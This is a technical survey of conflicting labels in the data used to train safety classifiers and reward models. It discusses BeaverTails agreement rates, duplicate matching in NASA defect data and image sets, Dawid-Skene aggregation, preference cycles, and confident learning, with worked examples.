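# Conflicting labels on identical inputs: do label-noise methods from classification work for reward models and safety classifiers?

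## Background on label conflicts, reward models and safety classifiers

A label conflict occurs when the same input in a dataset has two or more different labels. Conflicts are common in judgements of whether a text is harmful and judgements of which of two responses is better, both of which developers use to shape language models.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of conflicting harm labels from DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended tea for a cough. College-educated annotators, as a group, labelled the reply unsafe, presumably because it could pass for medical advice, while annotators with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

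*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of conflicting preference labels. Annotators compared two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that the choice depends on personal taste. Annotators ranked the two in opposite orders, and the paper attributes the disagreement to how much detail each person wanted.

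Classification researchers have long treated contradictory labels as errors and have many methods for finding and removing them. Whether those methods help with the tea and necklace examples depends on why people disagreed.

### Classification and label noise

In supervised classification, a developer gives each input a label from a fixed list of classes and trains a model to predict the labels of new inputs. The model typically outputs a probability for each class, and training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded labels more probable. If the training set contains the same photograph twice, labeled "cat" once and "dog" once, the two copies push the parameters in opposite directions, and no setting can make both labels highly probable.

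The standard account assumes that every input has one correct label, which the recorded label may or may not match. *Label noise* is the mismatch between the two. With only two classes, the *flip rate* is the probability that an annotator records the wrong label. If the flip rate depends only on the correct class, the noise is *class-conditional*. For example, every harmful text might have a 10% chance of being labeled harmless, and every harmless text a 5% chance of being labeled harmful. A *transition matrix* describes this kind of noise completely, and in the example it is a two-by-two table containing 90%, 10%, 5% and 95%. If the flip rate varies from input to input, the noise is *instance-dependent*, and the rate is usually higher for hard or ambiguous inputs.

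If each input has one correct label and the same text has been given two opposite labels, exactly one of them is wrong. A developer can drop the text from the training set (*exclusion*) instead of relabelling it or giving it less weight. Alternatively, the developer can keep the text with the label most annotators gave (the *majority-vote label*) and discard the others. A *soft label* records the split as a proportion, for example 0.7 when seven in ten annotators chose "harmful".

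### What a safety classifier learns from

A safety classifier is a model that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. Developers use it to screen what users send and what a chatbot sends back. It is trained on texts labeled safe or unsafe, often with a category of harm, but datasets differ in what the label describes. WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, has separate labels for the prompt and the response. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a single label for the question and answer together, and its guidelines count the pair as safe if the answer removes the risk in the question. A request for help with a crime, followed by a refusal, is therefore labeled safe.

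*CourtGuard* (2026) points out that many other moderation datasets treat the intent of the prompt as relevant in itself. So a developer who merges two datasets can end up with opposite labels on the same conversation, even if every annotator followed the instructions. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined parts of nine safety datasets and found that translating the old labels directly into one shared scheme introduced mismatch and noise. Three language models from different companies then relabeled the conversations, and annotators acting as expert judges decided the final labels for the disputed ones. A classifier trained on those final labels gets no information about which conversations were disputed.

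### From preference pairs to a reward model

A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses and a label recording which response is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs to train language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers then trained a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The contractors' rankings affected the language model only through this reward. The language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and the researchers adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting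 point.

Getting from choices to numbers takes a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses A and B with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, it gives the probability that an annotator prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The log-odds of preferring A to B equal the *reward gap*, which is A's reward minus B's. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this formula approximates human preferences and often works well in practice.

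Research on reward models used soft labels and exclusion, two of the standard responses to doubtful labels, almost from the start. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short video clips of a system's behaviour. The researchers stored a verdict of "equally good" as a fifty-fifty soft label and excluded pairs that the person could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random, on top of the randomness already in the formula.

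A reward model can also be judged on its *calibration*, the match between its predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident.

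### BeaverTails-330k

The safety labels and preference labels in BeaverTails come from the same pool of annotators, so differences in annotator quality are unlikely to explain any gap in agreement between the two. Ji and colleagues took questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers and collected several language-model answers to each. The larger release, BeaverTails-330k, has 16,851 questions and 99,734 unique question-answer pairs. These pairs have 333,963 safety annotations from different annotators, an average of 3.34 per pair. The smaller release, BeaverTails-30k, had only one annotator per pair, so its lack of conflicts between annotators is not evidence that a second annotator would have agreed.

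The annotators first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then saw several answers to the same question, with the safety labels attached, and ranked them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They judged helpfulness without regard to law or morality, so a detailed answer about a crime could rank first. For harmlessness, they had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. Each ranking yielded 361,903 preference pairs.

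Agreement between annotators was 81.68% on the safety label, 62.39% on helpfulness preference and 60.91% on harmlessness preference. Ji and colleagues give no formula for these rates, but the natural reading is the share of cases in which two annotators of the same item match. On that reading, safety agreement is well above chance, because 55.36% of the labels are "unsafe" and two people labelling at random in that proportion would match about 51% of the time. Random preferences between two responses would match 50% of the time, so the preference figures are only 11 or 12 points better than chance.

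The harmlessness figure is surprisingly low, given that the rule about safe and unsafe answers should settle many pairs in advance. Much of the disagreement is presumably over pairs in which both answers are safe or both are unsafe. Under the guidelines, annotators choose between such answers by looking for more objective evidence, a more neutral stance or less legal risk, and use their best judgement if these criteria don't settle the choice.

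Safety labels also have borderline cases. One BeaverTails question is how to make a floor slippery, and the answer suggests water, floor wax or butter. The dataset's label for this exchange is "safe", but when Oesterling and colleagues had language models label it, the verdicts split almost evenly between safe and unsafe.

All three rates describe a screened group of annotators, not people at large. The contracting firm chose about 70 annotators from roughly 200 candidates with a test that required them to match the research team's answers at least 90% of the time. Ji and colleagues concede that the annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data. A broader group would probably have disagreed more.

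Ji and colleagues used the smaller release to train a safety classifier, a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harmlessness. The cost model works like a reward model with the sign reversed. It is trained on both the harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels, so a single model can be exposed to both kinds of conflict. It did better on the task that was also easier for people, getting the safe/unsafe verdict right 95.62% of the time on held-out data but ordering only 74.37% of pairs as the annotators had.

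*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) groups the dataset's entries by question, keeps only questions with both safe and unsafe answers, and forms safe/unsafe pairs from them. It then relabels the data with a separate safety model because its criteria differ from the original ones. A sibling dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025), adds 166,800 preference annotations. Some treat helpfulness and harmlessness separately, while others give a single verdict that trades one off against the other.

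### Early agreement figures from two laboratories

Two laboratories published agreement figures for preferences the year before BeaverTails. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The researchers considered both rates quite high.

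At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues reported about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, which they considered poor. OpenAI's figure is about ten points higher, but it measures agreement among annotators. Anthropic's figure also comes from about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative. OpenAI gave its annotators detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, whereas Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The gap is therefore poor evidence about which laboratory's annotators were more careful.

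### Slips, unclear instructions and real differences

An agreement rate does not show why annotators disagree. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes. First, an annotator may misunderstand the task or carry it out wrongly. Some DICES raters, for example, marked conversations unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's response. Second, the instructions may be unclear. Other raters marked a response unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy did not specify whether changing the subject was good enough. Third, annotators may hold different views of what is harmful, which is how Oesterling and colleagues interpret the tea example.

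The remedy for conflicting labels depends on the cause. Training and quality control address slips, and better wording addresses unclear instructions. When annotators really differ in judgement, someone has to decide whose view should count. Taking a majority vote makes that decision without discussion.

The causes are hard to separate in practice, as in the early weeks of BeaverTails. Annotators at first gave a single overall verdict on safety and ranked the answers in the same pass. They and the researchers disagreed over how a chatbot should handle marijuana legalisation and gun control, and over whether a factually wrong answer counts as harmful. The researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. After they split the task into two stages, with the 14 categories as a checklist, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. Unclear instructions had presumably caused many of the conflicts.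 But the checklist may also have imposed the researchers' view on questions where the annotators really differed, which would raise agreement too. Oesterling and colleagues argue that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means choosing between values.

Existing terminology does not consistently separate mistakes from disagreement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts both as label noise and reserves "preference ambiguity" for cases where several responses are valid for users with different intentions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent annotations as errors. It models disagreement as real only when annotators agree on which response is better but differ over how good each one is. That definition excludes the necklace pair, which received opposite rankings.

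*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators may also have no preference between two responses and pick one because the task requires an answer. These labels fit none of the three causes well. They are neither slips nor considered judgements, and nothing in the dataset identifies them.

According to the same paper, the usual RLHF procedure assumes that combining annotators' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. This is plausible when the disagreement comes from slips. If ten people look at a blurred photograph of a cat and three of them answer "dog", the majority is probably right, and the three labels can be discarded. But if seven of ten people want the short answer about necklaces, the other three have made no mistake, and deleting their labels removes correct information about what they want. Classical label-noise methods were developed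 on problems like the photograph. Which of these sources of conflict do they assume, and what do they do to safety and preference data when the conflict has a different source?

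## Finding and removing duplicate inputs with conflicting labels

The simplest classical remedy for label conflicts, which requires no trained model, is to find inputs that occur more than once, compare the labels on the copies, and delete or repair the copies whose labels conflict.

### The procedure

The developer first chooses a *matching key*, the part of each record that must be the same for two records to count as one input. The strictest key is the exact text. A *feature vector*, a list of measurements that represents the input, is looser because different inputs can have the same measurements. Near-duplicate matching is looser still and might pair two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words.

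The key used to group duplicates has to include everything the label describes. Grouping BeaverTails examples by question alone would put a refusal and a set of criminal instructions in the same group, and make their correct safety labels look like a conflict. If a developer merges datasets that define harm differently, the key also has to include the definition.

A program then groups the records by key and flags every group with more than one label. This is quick and mechanical with exact keys, but near-duplicates need a further check because similar inputs can deserve different labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) uses a language model for this check on records from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data. The model has to work out what each user wanted and judge for itself whether the chosen response was really better before comparing the two records. Its instructions limit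 it to reporting contradictions where a label should strictly be flipped, which excludes pairs where either response could reasonably be preferred. This is a sensible attempt to separate labeling errors from differences in taste, though it relies on the model's opinion to tell them apart.

Finally, the developer decides what to do with the flagged groups. Suppose ten people labelled the same text, seven as harmful and three as harmless. There are four main options:

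- Delete all ten copies, so that the classifier learns nothing from this text.
- Keep the majority-vote label, so that the classifier sees an undisputed "harmful".
- Relabel the text, usually by asking an expert or a stronger model, whose verdict replaces all ten.
- Keep every copy. Training then pulls the classifier's predicted probability of harm towards 0.7, the value that makes the ten recorded labels most probable.

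### NASA's software-defect data

The first option has a well-documented history in software engineering. NASA released datasets describing modules (small units of code) from its own software. Each row has about 20 to 40 measurements of a module, such as its number of lines and operators, and a label marking it as defective or not. NASA did not publish the code, so researchers could match modules only by their measurements.

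Gray, Bowes and colleagues (2011) cleaned 13 of these datasets in *The misuse of the NASA metrics data program data sets*, removing between 6% and 90% of the recorded values in each. Gray (2012) explains the matching step in *Software Defect Prediction Using Static Code Metrics*. He put all the rows into a mathematical set, which keeps one copy of each combination of measurements and label. If the same measurements still appeared twice, the two rows had opposite labels, and he removed both. This stage deleted 90% of the rows in the PC5 dataset and 79% in MC1.

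Most of the deleted rows were plain repeats, but conflicts were still common in some of the datasets. In *Data Quality*, Shepperd, Song and colleagues (2012) counted the conflicts before any cleaning. In JM1, 889 of 10,878 modules (8%) had the same measurements as a module with the opposite label, as did 253 of 2,107 (12%) in KC1 and 1,725 of 17,186 (10%) in PC5.

The order of deletion affects which modules stay in the data. Suppose modules 1 and 3 are identical and both labelled defective, while module 2 has the same measurements and the opposite label. If a program deletes the conflicting pair 1 and 2 first, module 3 stays because nothing conflicts with it any more. Shepperd and colleagues therefore remove repeats first and conflicts second, as Gray did. But this loses the number of modules that had each label. If 99 modules with the same measurements are sound and one is defective, removing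 repeats leaves one of each, and removing conflicts then deletes both. Applied to harm labels, the same rule would treat a 99-to-1 vote like a tie.

The number of conflicts can also depend on how the matching program handles blanks. The NASA data exists in two versions, NASA's own and one from the Promise repository, a public archive. PC2 has 5,589 modules in both, but Shepperd and colleagues counted no conflicting modules in NASA's version and 100 in the Promise version. NASA's version has blanks in 4,004 rows, which Gray traced to a division by zero in one of the measurements. Of the 12 datasets that can be compared, the number of repeated rows differs between versions in the seven where NASA's version has blanks and is the same in the other five. This is probably because the matching program never treated one blank as equal to another.

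Gray thought it was sometimes reasonable to keep conflicting rows, because defective modules are rare enough that researchers may want every example, and some learning methods cope well with contradictory labels. Conflicts in the test data limit measured accuracy, because a classifier cannot give two answers to the same input. Shepperd and colleagues warn that removing these conflicts can make results over-optimistic. Results for a safety classifier can be over-optimistic for the same reason if it is tested only on undisputed texts, since its users will also send it disputed ones.

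*The Jinx on the NASA software defect data sets* reports further erroneous records that remained in the data after cleaning with Shepperd and colleagues' rules.

### Duplicate photographs with different labels

Photograph collections have similar conflicts, and researchers found many of them by accident. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, wanted to measure how far a neural network memorises individual training images. They used the loss, which is the penalty for giving the recorded label a low probability. They nudged an image's pixels slightly in random directions and measured how much the gradient of the loss changed:

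$$\text{Curv}(x) = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert \nabla_x\big[L_t(x+hv_i) - L_t(x)\big]\right\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the image, $L_t$ is the loss at training pass $t$, $h$ is a small step size and each $v_i$ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s. A high value means the loss curves sharply around that image.

Garg and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR100 and another on ImageNet, two standard sets of labelled photographs. They left out weight decay, a penalty that discourages memorisation. Of the 60 CIFAR100 images with the highest curvature, 36 belonged to duplicated pairs with conflicting labels, as did 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet. To fit both labels, a network has to place a boundary between two almost identical pictures, so its output changes abruptly there and curvature is high. The method does not find duplicates with matching labels, because they need no such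 boundary. It found only a few of the conflicting pairs when the researchers restored weight decay.

A blog post about the paper, *The worst kind of duplicate*, suggests that image hashing, which computes a short fingerprint for each picture, would probably be a simpler way to find these pairs. That seems right for duplicates, but hashing cannot detect a mislabelled image that has no copy.

Some of the conflicting pairs contain no wrong label. One CIFAR100 photograph appears once as "girl" and once as "baby", and both labels are correct. An ImageNet picture of a bottle of wine and a corkscrew appears twice, with one copy labeled for each object. These conflicts arise because each image gets only one label, and deleting both copies would remove two correct labels.

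### Conflicts without any error

A conflict can also arise without error when the data leaves out something the label depends on. Gray thinks this probably explains part of the NASA conflicts. Two short methods in a program can have the same number of lines, operators and function calls but do different things, and only one may have a bug. Both labels are then correct, but the measurements are too coarse to tell the methods apart. Gray and colleagues recommended recording finer measurements, and Gray gives character count as an example.

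In symbols, suppose the correct label is $y = f(x, z)$, but the dataset records only $x$. The share of positive labels among records with the same $x$ is then

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, f(x,z)$$

This can be any number between 0 and 1, even though every label is right. In the necklace example, $z$ is how much detail the reader wants. For a harm label, it might be the earlier part of the conversation or the user's age. Deleting the conflicting records leaves $z$ unrecorded, whereas adding it would turn one contradictory input into two consistent ones.

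A more detailed key will not settle every case. In *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2021) looked for modules whose labels changed across several versions of a project even though their source code stayed the same. Since the code is identical, either one of the labels is wrong or the relevant difference lies outside the module.

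### From agreement to a flip rate

If every conflict is an error, agreement between annotators reveals how often they make errors. Assume that each item has one correct label and that each annotator independently records the wrong one with probability $e$, the flip rate. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

Solving for the flip rate gives

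$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

A second solution, above one half, would mean that annotators are usually wrong. The table shows the formula's results for the agreement rates Ji and colleagues reported for BeaverTails, and then what would happen if each item had three labels, roughly the real average for safety.

| Judgement | Agreement | Flip rate | Unanimous items | Unanimous label correct | Majority label correct, all items |
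|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 81.68% | 10% | 73% | 99.9% | 97% |
| Helpfulness | 62.39% | 25% | 44% | 96.4% | 84% |
| Harmlessness | 60.91% | 27% | 41% | 95.4% | 82% |

The helpfulness row shows why exclusion is attractive. With a flip rate of exactly 0.25, all three annotators are right on $0.75^3$ = 42.19% of items and all three are wrong on $0.25^3$ = 1.56%. Unanimous items make up 43.75% of the data, and 96.4% of their labels are correct, compared with 75% for a single annotator.

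The remaining 56.25% of items have a two-to-one split. On these, the majority is right 75% of the time, no better than a single annotator, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two. A developer with plenty of data might well discard these items.

But the 96.4% depends heavily on the assumption that every item is equally hard. If annotators instead always got a quarter of the pairs right and guessed on the rest, agreement would be 62.5%, the same as with a uniform flip rate of 25%. The share of unanimous items would also stay at 43.75%, because the agreement rate determines that share when each item has three binary labels. Yet only 78.6% of the unanimous verdicts would be correct, because many would come from guessing, and the average flip rate would be 37.5% rather than 25%.

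If the flip rate varies between items, the formula gives only a lower bound on the average rate. The estimate is also too low if annotators tend to make the same mistakes, because shared errors count as agreement. The same level of agreement could also occur without any errors, if annotators want different things.

### Dawid-Skene: weighing the annotators

A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each annotator's reliability and the correct labels together. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they were trying to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the move from majority voting to such probabilistic models a milestone.

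The model gives each annotator a *confusion matrix*, which is a transition matrix for one person. For annotator $m$, the entry $h_m(k \mid c)$ is the probability of recording label $k$ when the correct label is $c$. If $\pi_c$ is the share of items whose correct label is $c$, the probability that $c$ is correct for a particular item is

$$P(c \mid k_1, \ldots, k_M) \propto \pi_c \prod_{m=1}^{M} h_m(k_m \mid c)$$

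where $k_1$ to $k_M$ are the labels that the $M$ annotators gave it.

Neither the confusion matrices nor the correct labels are known, so the algorithm alternates between estimating each. It starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's confusion matrix from that guess. It then uses the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label, re-estimates the matrices from those probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

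Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each label the same 100 texts as harmful or harmless. All three agree on 47 texts. The other two outvote Ana on 11, Ben on 21 and Cleo on 21. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that harmful and harmless texts are equally common and that each person is equally accurate on both.

1. Taking the majority as correct, Ana's accuracy is 89%, and Ben's and Cleo's are 79%.
2. On the 11 texts where Ana stands alone, either she is right and the other two are wrong, with weight 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039, or the reverse is true, with weight 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069. Ana's label therefore has a 36% chance of being correct.
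3. The algorithm recalculates everyone's accuracy, counting each of those 11 texts as 36% a success for Ana and 64% a success for the others. Ana now has 88%, and Ben and Cleo have 75%.
4. With these accuracies, the chance that Ana is right when she stands alone rises to 46%, and in the next round to just over 50%. It eventually settles at 78%, with an accuracy of 95% for Ana and 70% for the other two.

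The algorithm overrules the majority on all 11 texts, based on evidence from the other 89. Ben and Cleo each agree with Ana on 68 texts but with each other on only 58, as expected if Ana is accurate and the other two make unrelated mistakes.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the assumptions behind this: annotators behave the same way throughout, their answers depend on an item only through its correct label, and their errors are independent once that label is fixed. The second assumption rules out instance-dependent noise, so the basic model cannot represent texts that everyone finds difficult. The alternating procedure is also not generally guaranteed to find the best solution.

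The data must show which annotator gave each label, and enough items must have labels from more than one annotator. With only two annotators, a disagreement doesn't show which one was wrong. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the algorithm to combine labels from two language models, but set the starting values from 400 human-labelled examples and built in the assumption that both models were usually right.

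A harder problem for safety data is that the algorithm measures reliability by agreement with other people. If Ben and Cleo shared a stricter view of what counts as harmful, they would agree with each other more often, and Ana's consistent dissent would look like a high error rate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes checking instead whether each annotator gives the same answer to equivalent questions. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, so a majority-vote label can depend a good deal on which annotators are included. The paper acknowledges that this check can fail too, because someone who always reads "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass it even if the developer meant something else.

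### Matching preference pairs

Preference data needs one more step before matching. A record typically lists a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, in that order. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which draws on a pool of about 40 million public preference pairs, removes duplicates by comparing all three fields. *TOUMAII* (2026), a dataset of 4.5 million pairs about using software tools, compares the same fields to find overlaps between its subsets.

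This kind of key finds repeated records but misses contradictory ones. If one annotator prefers the long answer about necklaces and another prefers the short one, the first record is ordered (question, long, short) and the second (question, short, long). Their keys differ, so both records stay in the data, unflagged. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* pipeline tries to catch contradictory preferences, but at a later stage and with trained reward models.

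The developer can fix this by putting the two responses in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, before matching. The key is the prompt plus the ordered pair, and a separate field records which response won. Both necklace records now have the same key and opposite labels, so the developer can delete them, take a majority vote, relabel them or keep both, as with any other conflict.

Even the right matching key will find few conflicts if each pair has only one label. *SP^2DPO* (2026) checked 61,135 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and found 11 records with a repeated prompt identifier. It kept the first record in each case, so if any repeats had disagreed, their order in the file would have determined which label was kept. The small number of repeats is no evidence that the preferences are uncontroversial, because hardly any pair had a second label that could conflict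 with the first. If 25% of the labels in such a dataset were flipped, duplicate matching would find almost none of the errors.

### Cycles

Even when each pair of responses is labeled only once, labels can contradict each other indirectly if a prompt has three or more responses. Suppose A was preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward model can fit all three labels, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

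Such cycles can appear when different people compare different pairs, or when one judge considers each pair separately. They cannot appear in a single annotator's ranking, the format used for BeaverTails and InstructGPT.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Cheems*, looked for conflicting preferences while building a Chinese benchmark for reward models. Each prompt had five responses, and different annotators compared overlapping groups of three. For each prompt, Wen and colleagues drew a graph with an arrow from the preferred response to the other one in each pair. A depth-first search follows the arrows and reports a cycle whenever it returns to a response already on its path. They merged the responses in each cycle into a tie, repeated the search until no cycles remained, and obtained a partial ranking from the resulting graph.

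They then compared the original verdicts with the final rankings. For human annotators, the conflict rate was 20% on prompts from public datasets and 22% on instructions from real users. For GPT-4o, it was 26% and 32%. Merging the responses in a cycle, which assumes they are about equally good, is milder than deleting them.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, deleted conflicting verdicts. They had a language model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare responses from many models, showing it each pair in both orders because such judges often favour one position. If the verdict changed with the order, they recorded a tie. They then treated each verdict as an arrow between two responses and looked for groups in which the arrows lead from every member to every other, a sign of cyclic preferences. About 68% of the responses were in such a group. Within each group, they ranked the responses by number of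 wins and deleted the verdicts that contradicted this ranking, which left about 80% of the data.

A smaller model trained on the verdicts that remained after removing the cycles was more consistent. The share of its responses in cycles fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, while deleting a random 20% of the data had little effect. But the model's agreement with human judges rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

The case for deleting verdicts is strongest if one true ranking exists. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) argues that correct verdicts then fit the ranking and take part in few cycles, while wrong ones contradict many other verdicts. A verdict in many cycles is therefore more likely to be wrong.

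Cycles can also arise when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this example, known as Condorcet's voting paradox, to show that some group preferences cannot be captured by any reward model.

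A missing feature can have the same effect. UltraFeedback rates each response on several criteria, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) used these ratings to build cycles of three responses in which each beats one of the others on a different criterion. For example, A might beat B on helpfulness, B might beat C on honesty, and C might beat A on following instructions. If the dataset leaves out the criterion, these verdicts look contradictory, and a developer who deletes them loses three correct comparisons. Including the criterion in the matching key removes the cycle.

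## Detecting wrong labels with a trained model

Most training examples have only one label and no copy elsewhere in the dataset, so comparing labels on identical inputs cannot reveal their errors. The usual remedy is to train a model on the data, errors included, and look for examples where its predictions disagree with the recorded label. This works only if the model learns the general pattern from the correct labels without learning the errors.

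### Majority and consensus filters

Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, split the training data into several parts. For each part, they trained several different classifiers on the other parts and used them to predict the labels of the part left out. This cross-validation ensures that no classifier checks a label it was trained on. A *majority filter* removes an example if more than half of the classifiers predict a different label from the recorded one, while a *consensus filter* removes it only if all of them do. The developer then trains the final classifier on the remaining examples.

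Suppose each of $m$ classifiers has a probability $p$ of rejecting a correct label, and their mistakes are independent. The majority filter then discards a correctly labelled example with probability

$$\sum_{j>m/2}^{m} \binom{m}{j} p^j (1-p)^{m-j}$$

With three classifiers and $p = 0.2$, the majority filter discards 10.4% of correct examples and the consensus filter discards 0.8%. If each classifier also has a 20% chance of accepting a wrong label, the majority filter keeps 10.4% of the wrong labels and the consensus filter keeps 48.8%. Brodley and Friedl therefore recommend consensus filters when data is scarce and majority filters when it is plentiful.

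In tests on five datasets, with added errors of the kind that would naturally occur in each domain, filtering significantly improved accuracy at noise levels up to 30%.

The method assumes that label errors don't depend on the particular model, so any reasonable classifier will disagree with a wrong label. This fails if the errors are systematic, because classifiers trained on labels from a single flawed process can learn the flaw, and cross-validation will not reveal it. A filter can also mistake correct labels on unusual examples for errors. Brodley and Friedl hoped that at least one classifier would learn each such exception, in which case a consensus filter would keep it.

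They also list subjectivity as a cause of labelling error, alongside data-entry mistakes and inadequate information, and expect such errors wherever experts disagree. On that view, at least one group of annotators in the cough-and-tea example made a mistake.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed what is now probably the best-known detector, available as a software package called Cleanlab. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

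1. The developer uses cross-validation to get *out-of-sample* probabilities, meaning that each example's prediction comes from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class $j$, the method sets a threshold $t_j$ equal to the average predicted probability of $j$ among the examples labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j; x)$$

3. For each example, it finds the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, it takes the most probable one as the correct class. If there are none, it leaves the example out.
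4. It enters the results in a count matrix, with a row for each recorded label and a column for each supposedly correct one. Examples off the diagonal are suspected errors.
5. The developer removes the suspected errors and trains on the rest, giving extra weight to classes that lost many examples.

Using a separate threshold for each class corrects for a model that is over-confident about one class. If the model assigns probabilities that are too high to "dog", the threshold for "dog" rises as well.

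Some variants use the matrix only to estimate how many errors there are. Suppose 400 texts have the label "safe", and the method counts 280 of them as safe, counts 40 as unsafe, and leaves out 80. The share of errors among the counted texts is 40/320, or 12.5%, so the method estimates 50 errors among all 400. One variant then removes the 50 texts with the lowest predicted probability of being safe, whether or not they were among the 40 counted as unsafe.

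Confident learning assumes class-conditional noise. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the method finds every error exactly if the noise has this form and the predicted probabilities are not too far off. The proof also requires that examples of each class get their correct label more often than any other, as the slides for MIT's *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024) put it.

The paper defends the assumption by pointing out that a leopard is more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub". This is a good reason to think that errors depend on the class, but not that they depend only on the class. A blurred photo of a leopard is presumably mislabeled "jaguar" more often than a sharp one.

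The main experiments could not test the assumption because the researchers created the errors by flipping CIFAR-10 labels according to a transition matrix. On this data, confident learning outperformed seven other methods. On ImageNet, it estimated that 645 images of missiles were mislabeled as "projectile". But a missile is a projectile, so these labels are imprecise rather than false.

### One text with ten labels

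In the earlier example, seven people labelled a text unsafe and three labelled it safe, and the dataset keeps all ten copies. The model gives every copy a 0.7 probability of being unsafe and 0.3 of being safe. Suppose the thresholds are 0.65 for unsafe and 0.6 for safe.

The text reaches the unsafe threshold but not the safe one, so confident learning counts all ten copies as truly unsafe. It puts the three copies labelled "safe" in the cell for unsafe texts recorded as safe and removes them, as a majority vote would. The final classifier trains on the seven copies labelled "unsafe", which push its predicted probability towards 1 instead of 0.7.

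If the unsafe threshold is 0.8 instead, the text reaches neither threshold. The method leaves all ten copies out of the matrix and flags nothing, so the split survives. (The ranked variants could still remove the three safe copies, because 0.3 is a low probability for a text labelled safe.)

The text and its labels are the same in both cases. Only the rest of the dataset differs, and this changes the threshold because it is an average over everything labelled unsafe. The threshold is high if most of those texts are blatant threats and lower if many are borderline. A disputed text is therefore more likely to lose its minority labels in a dataset with many other disputed texts.

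The second case cannot arise if the theory's assumptions hold exactly. With class-conditional noise and perfect probabilities, every unsafe text has the same 0.7 chance of being labelled "unsafe" and every safe text has a lower chance, so the average over texts labelled "unsafe" can't exceed 0.7. A threshold of 0.8 means the model's probabilities are off or some texts are more disputed than others, which is instance-dependent noise.

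The developer also has to keep all ten copies in the same cross-validation fold. Otherwise the model that predicts the label for one copy will have trained on the others, and its prediction of 0.7 may just reproduce their labels.

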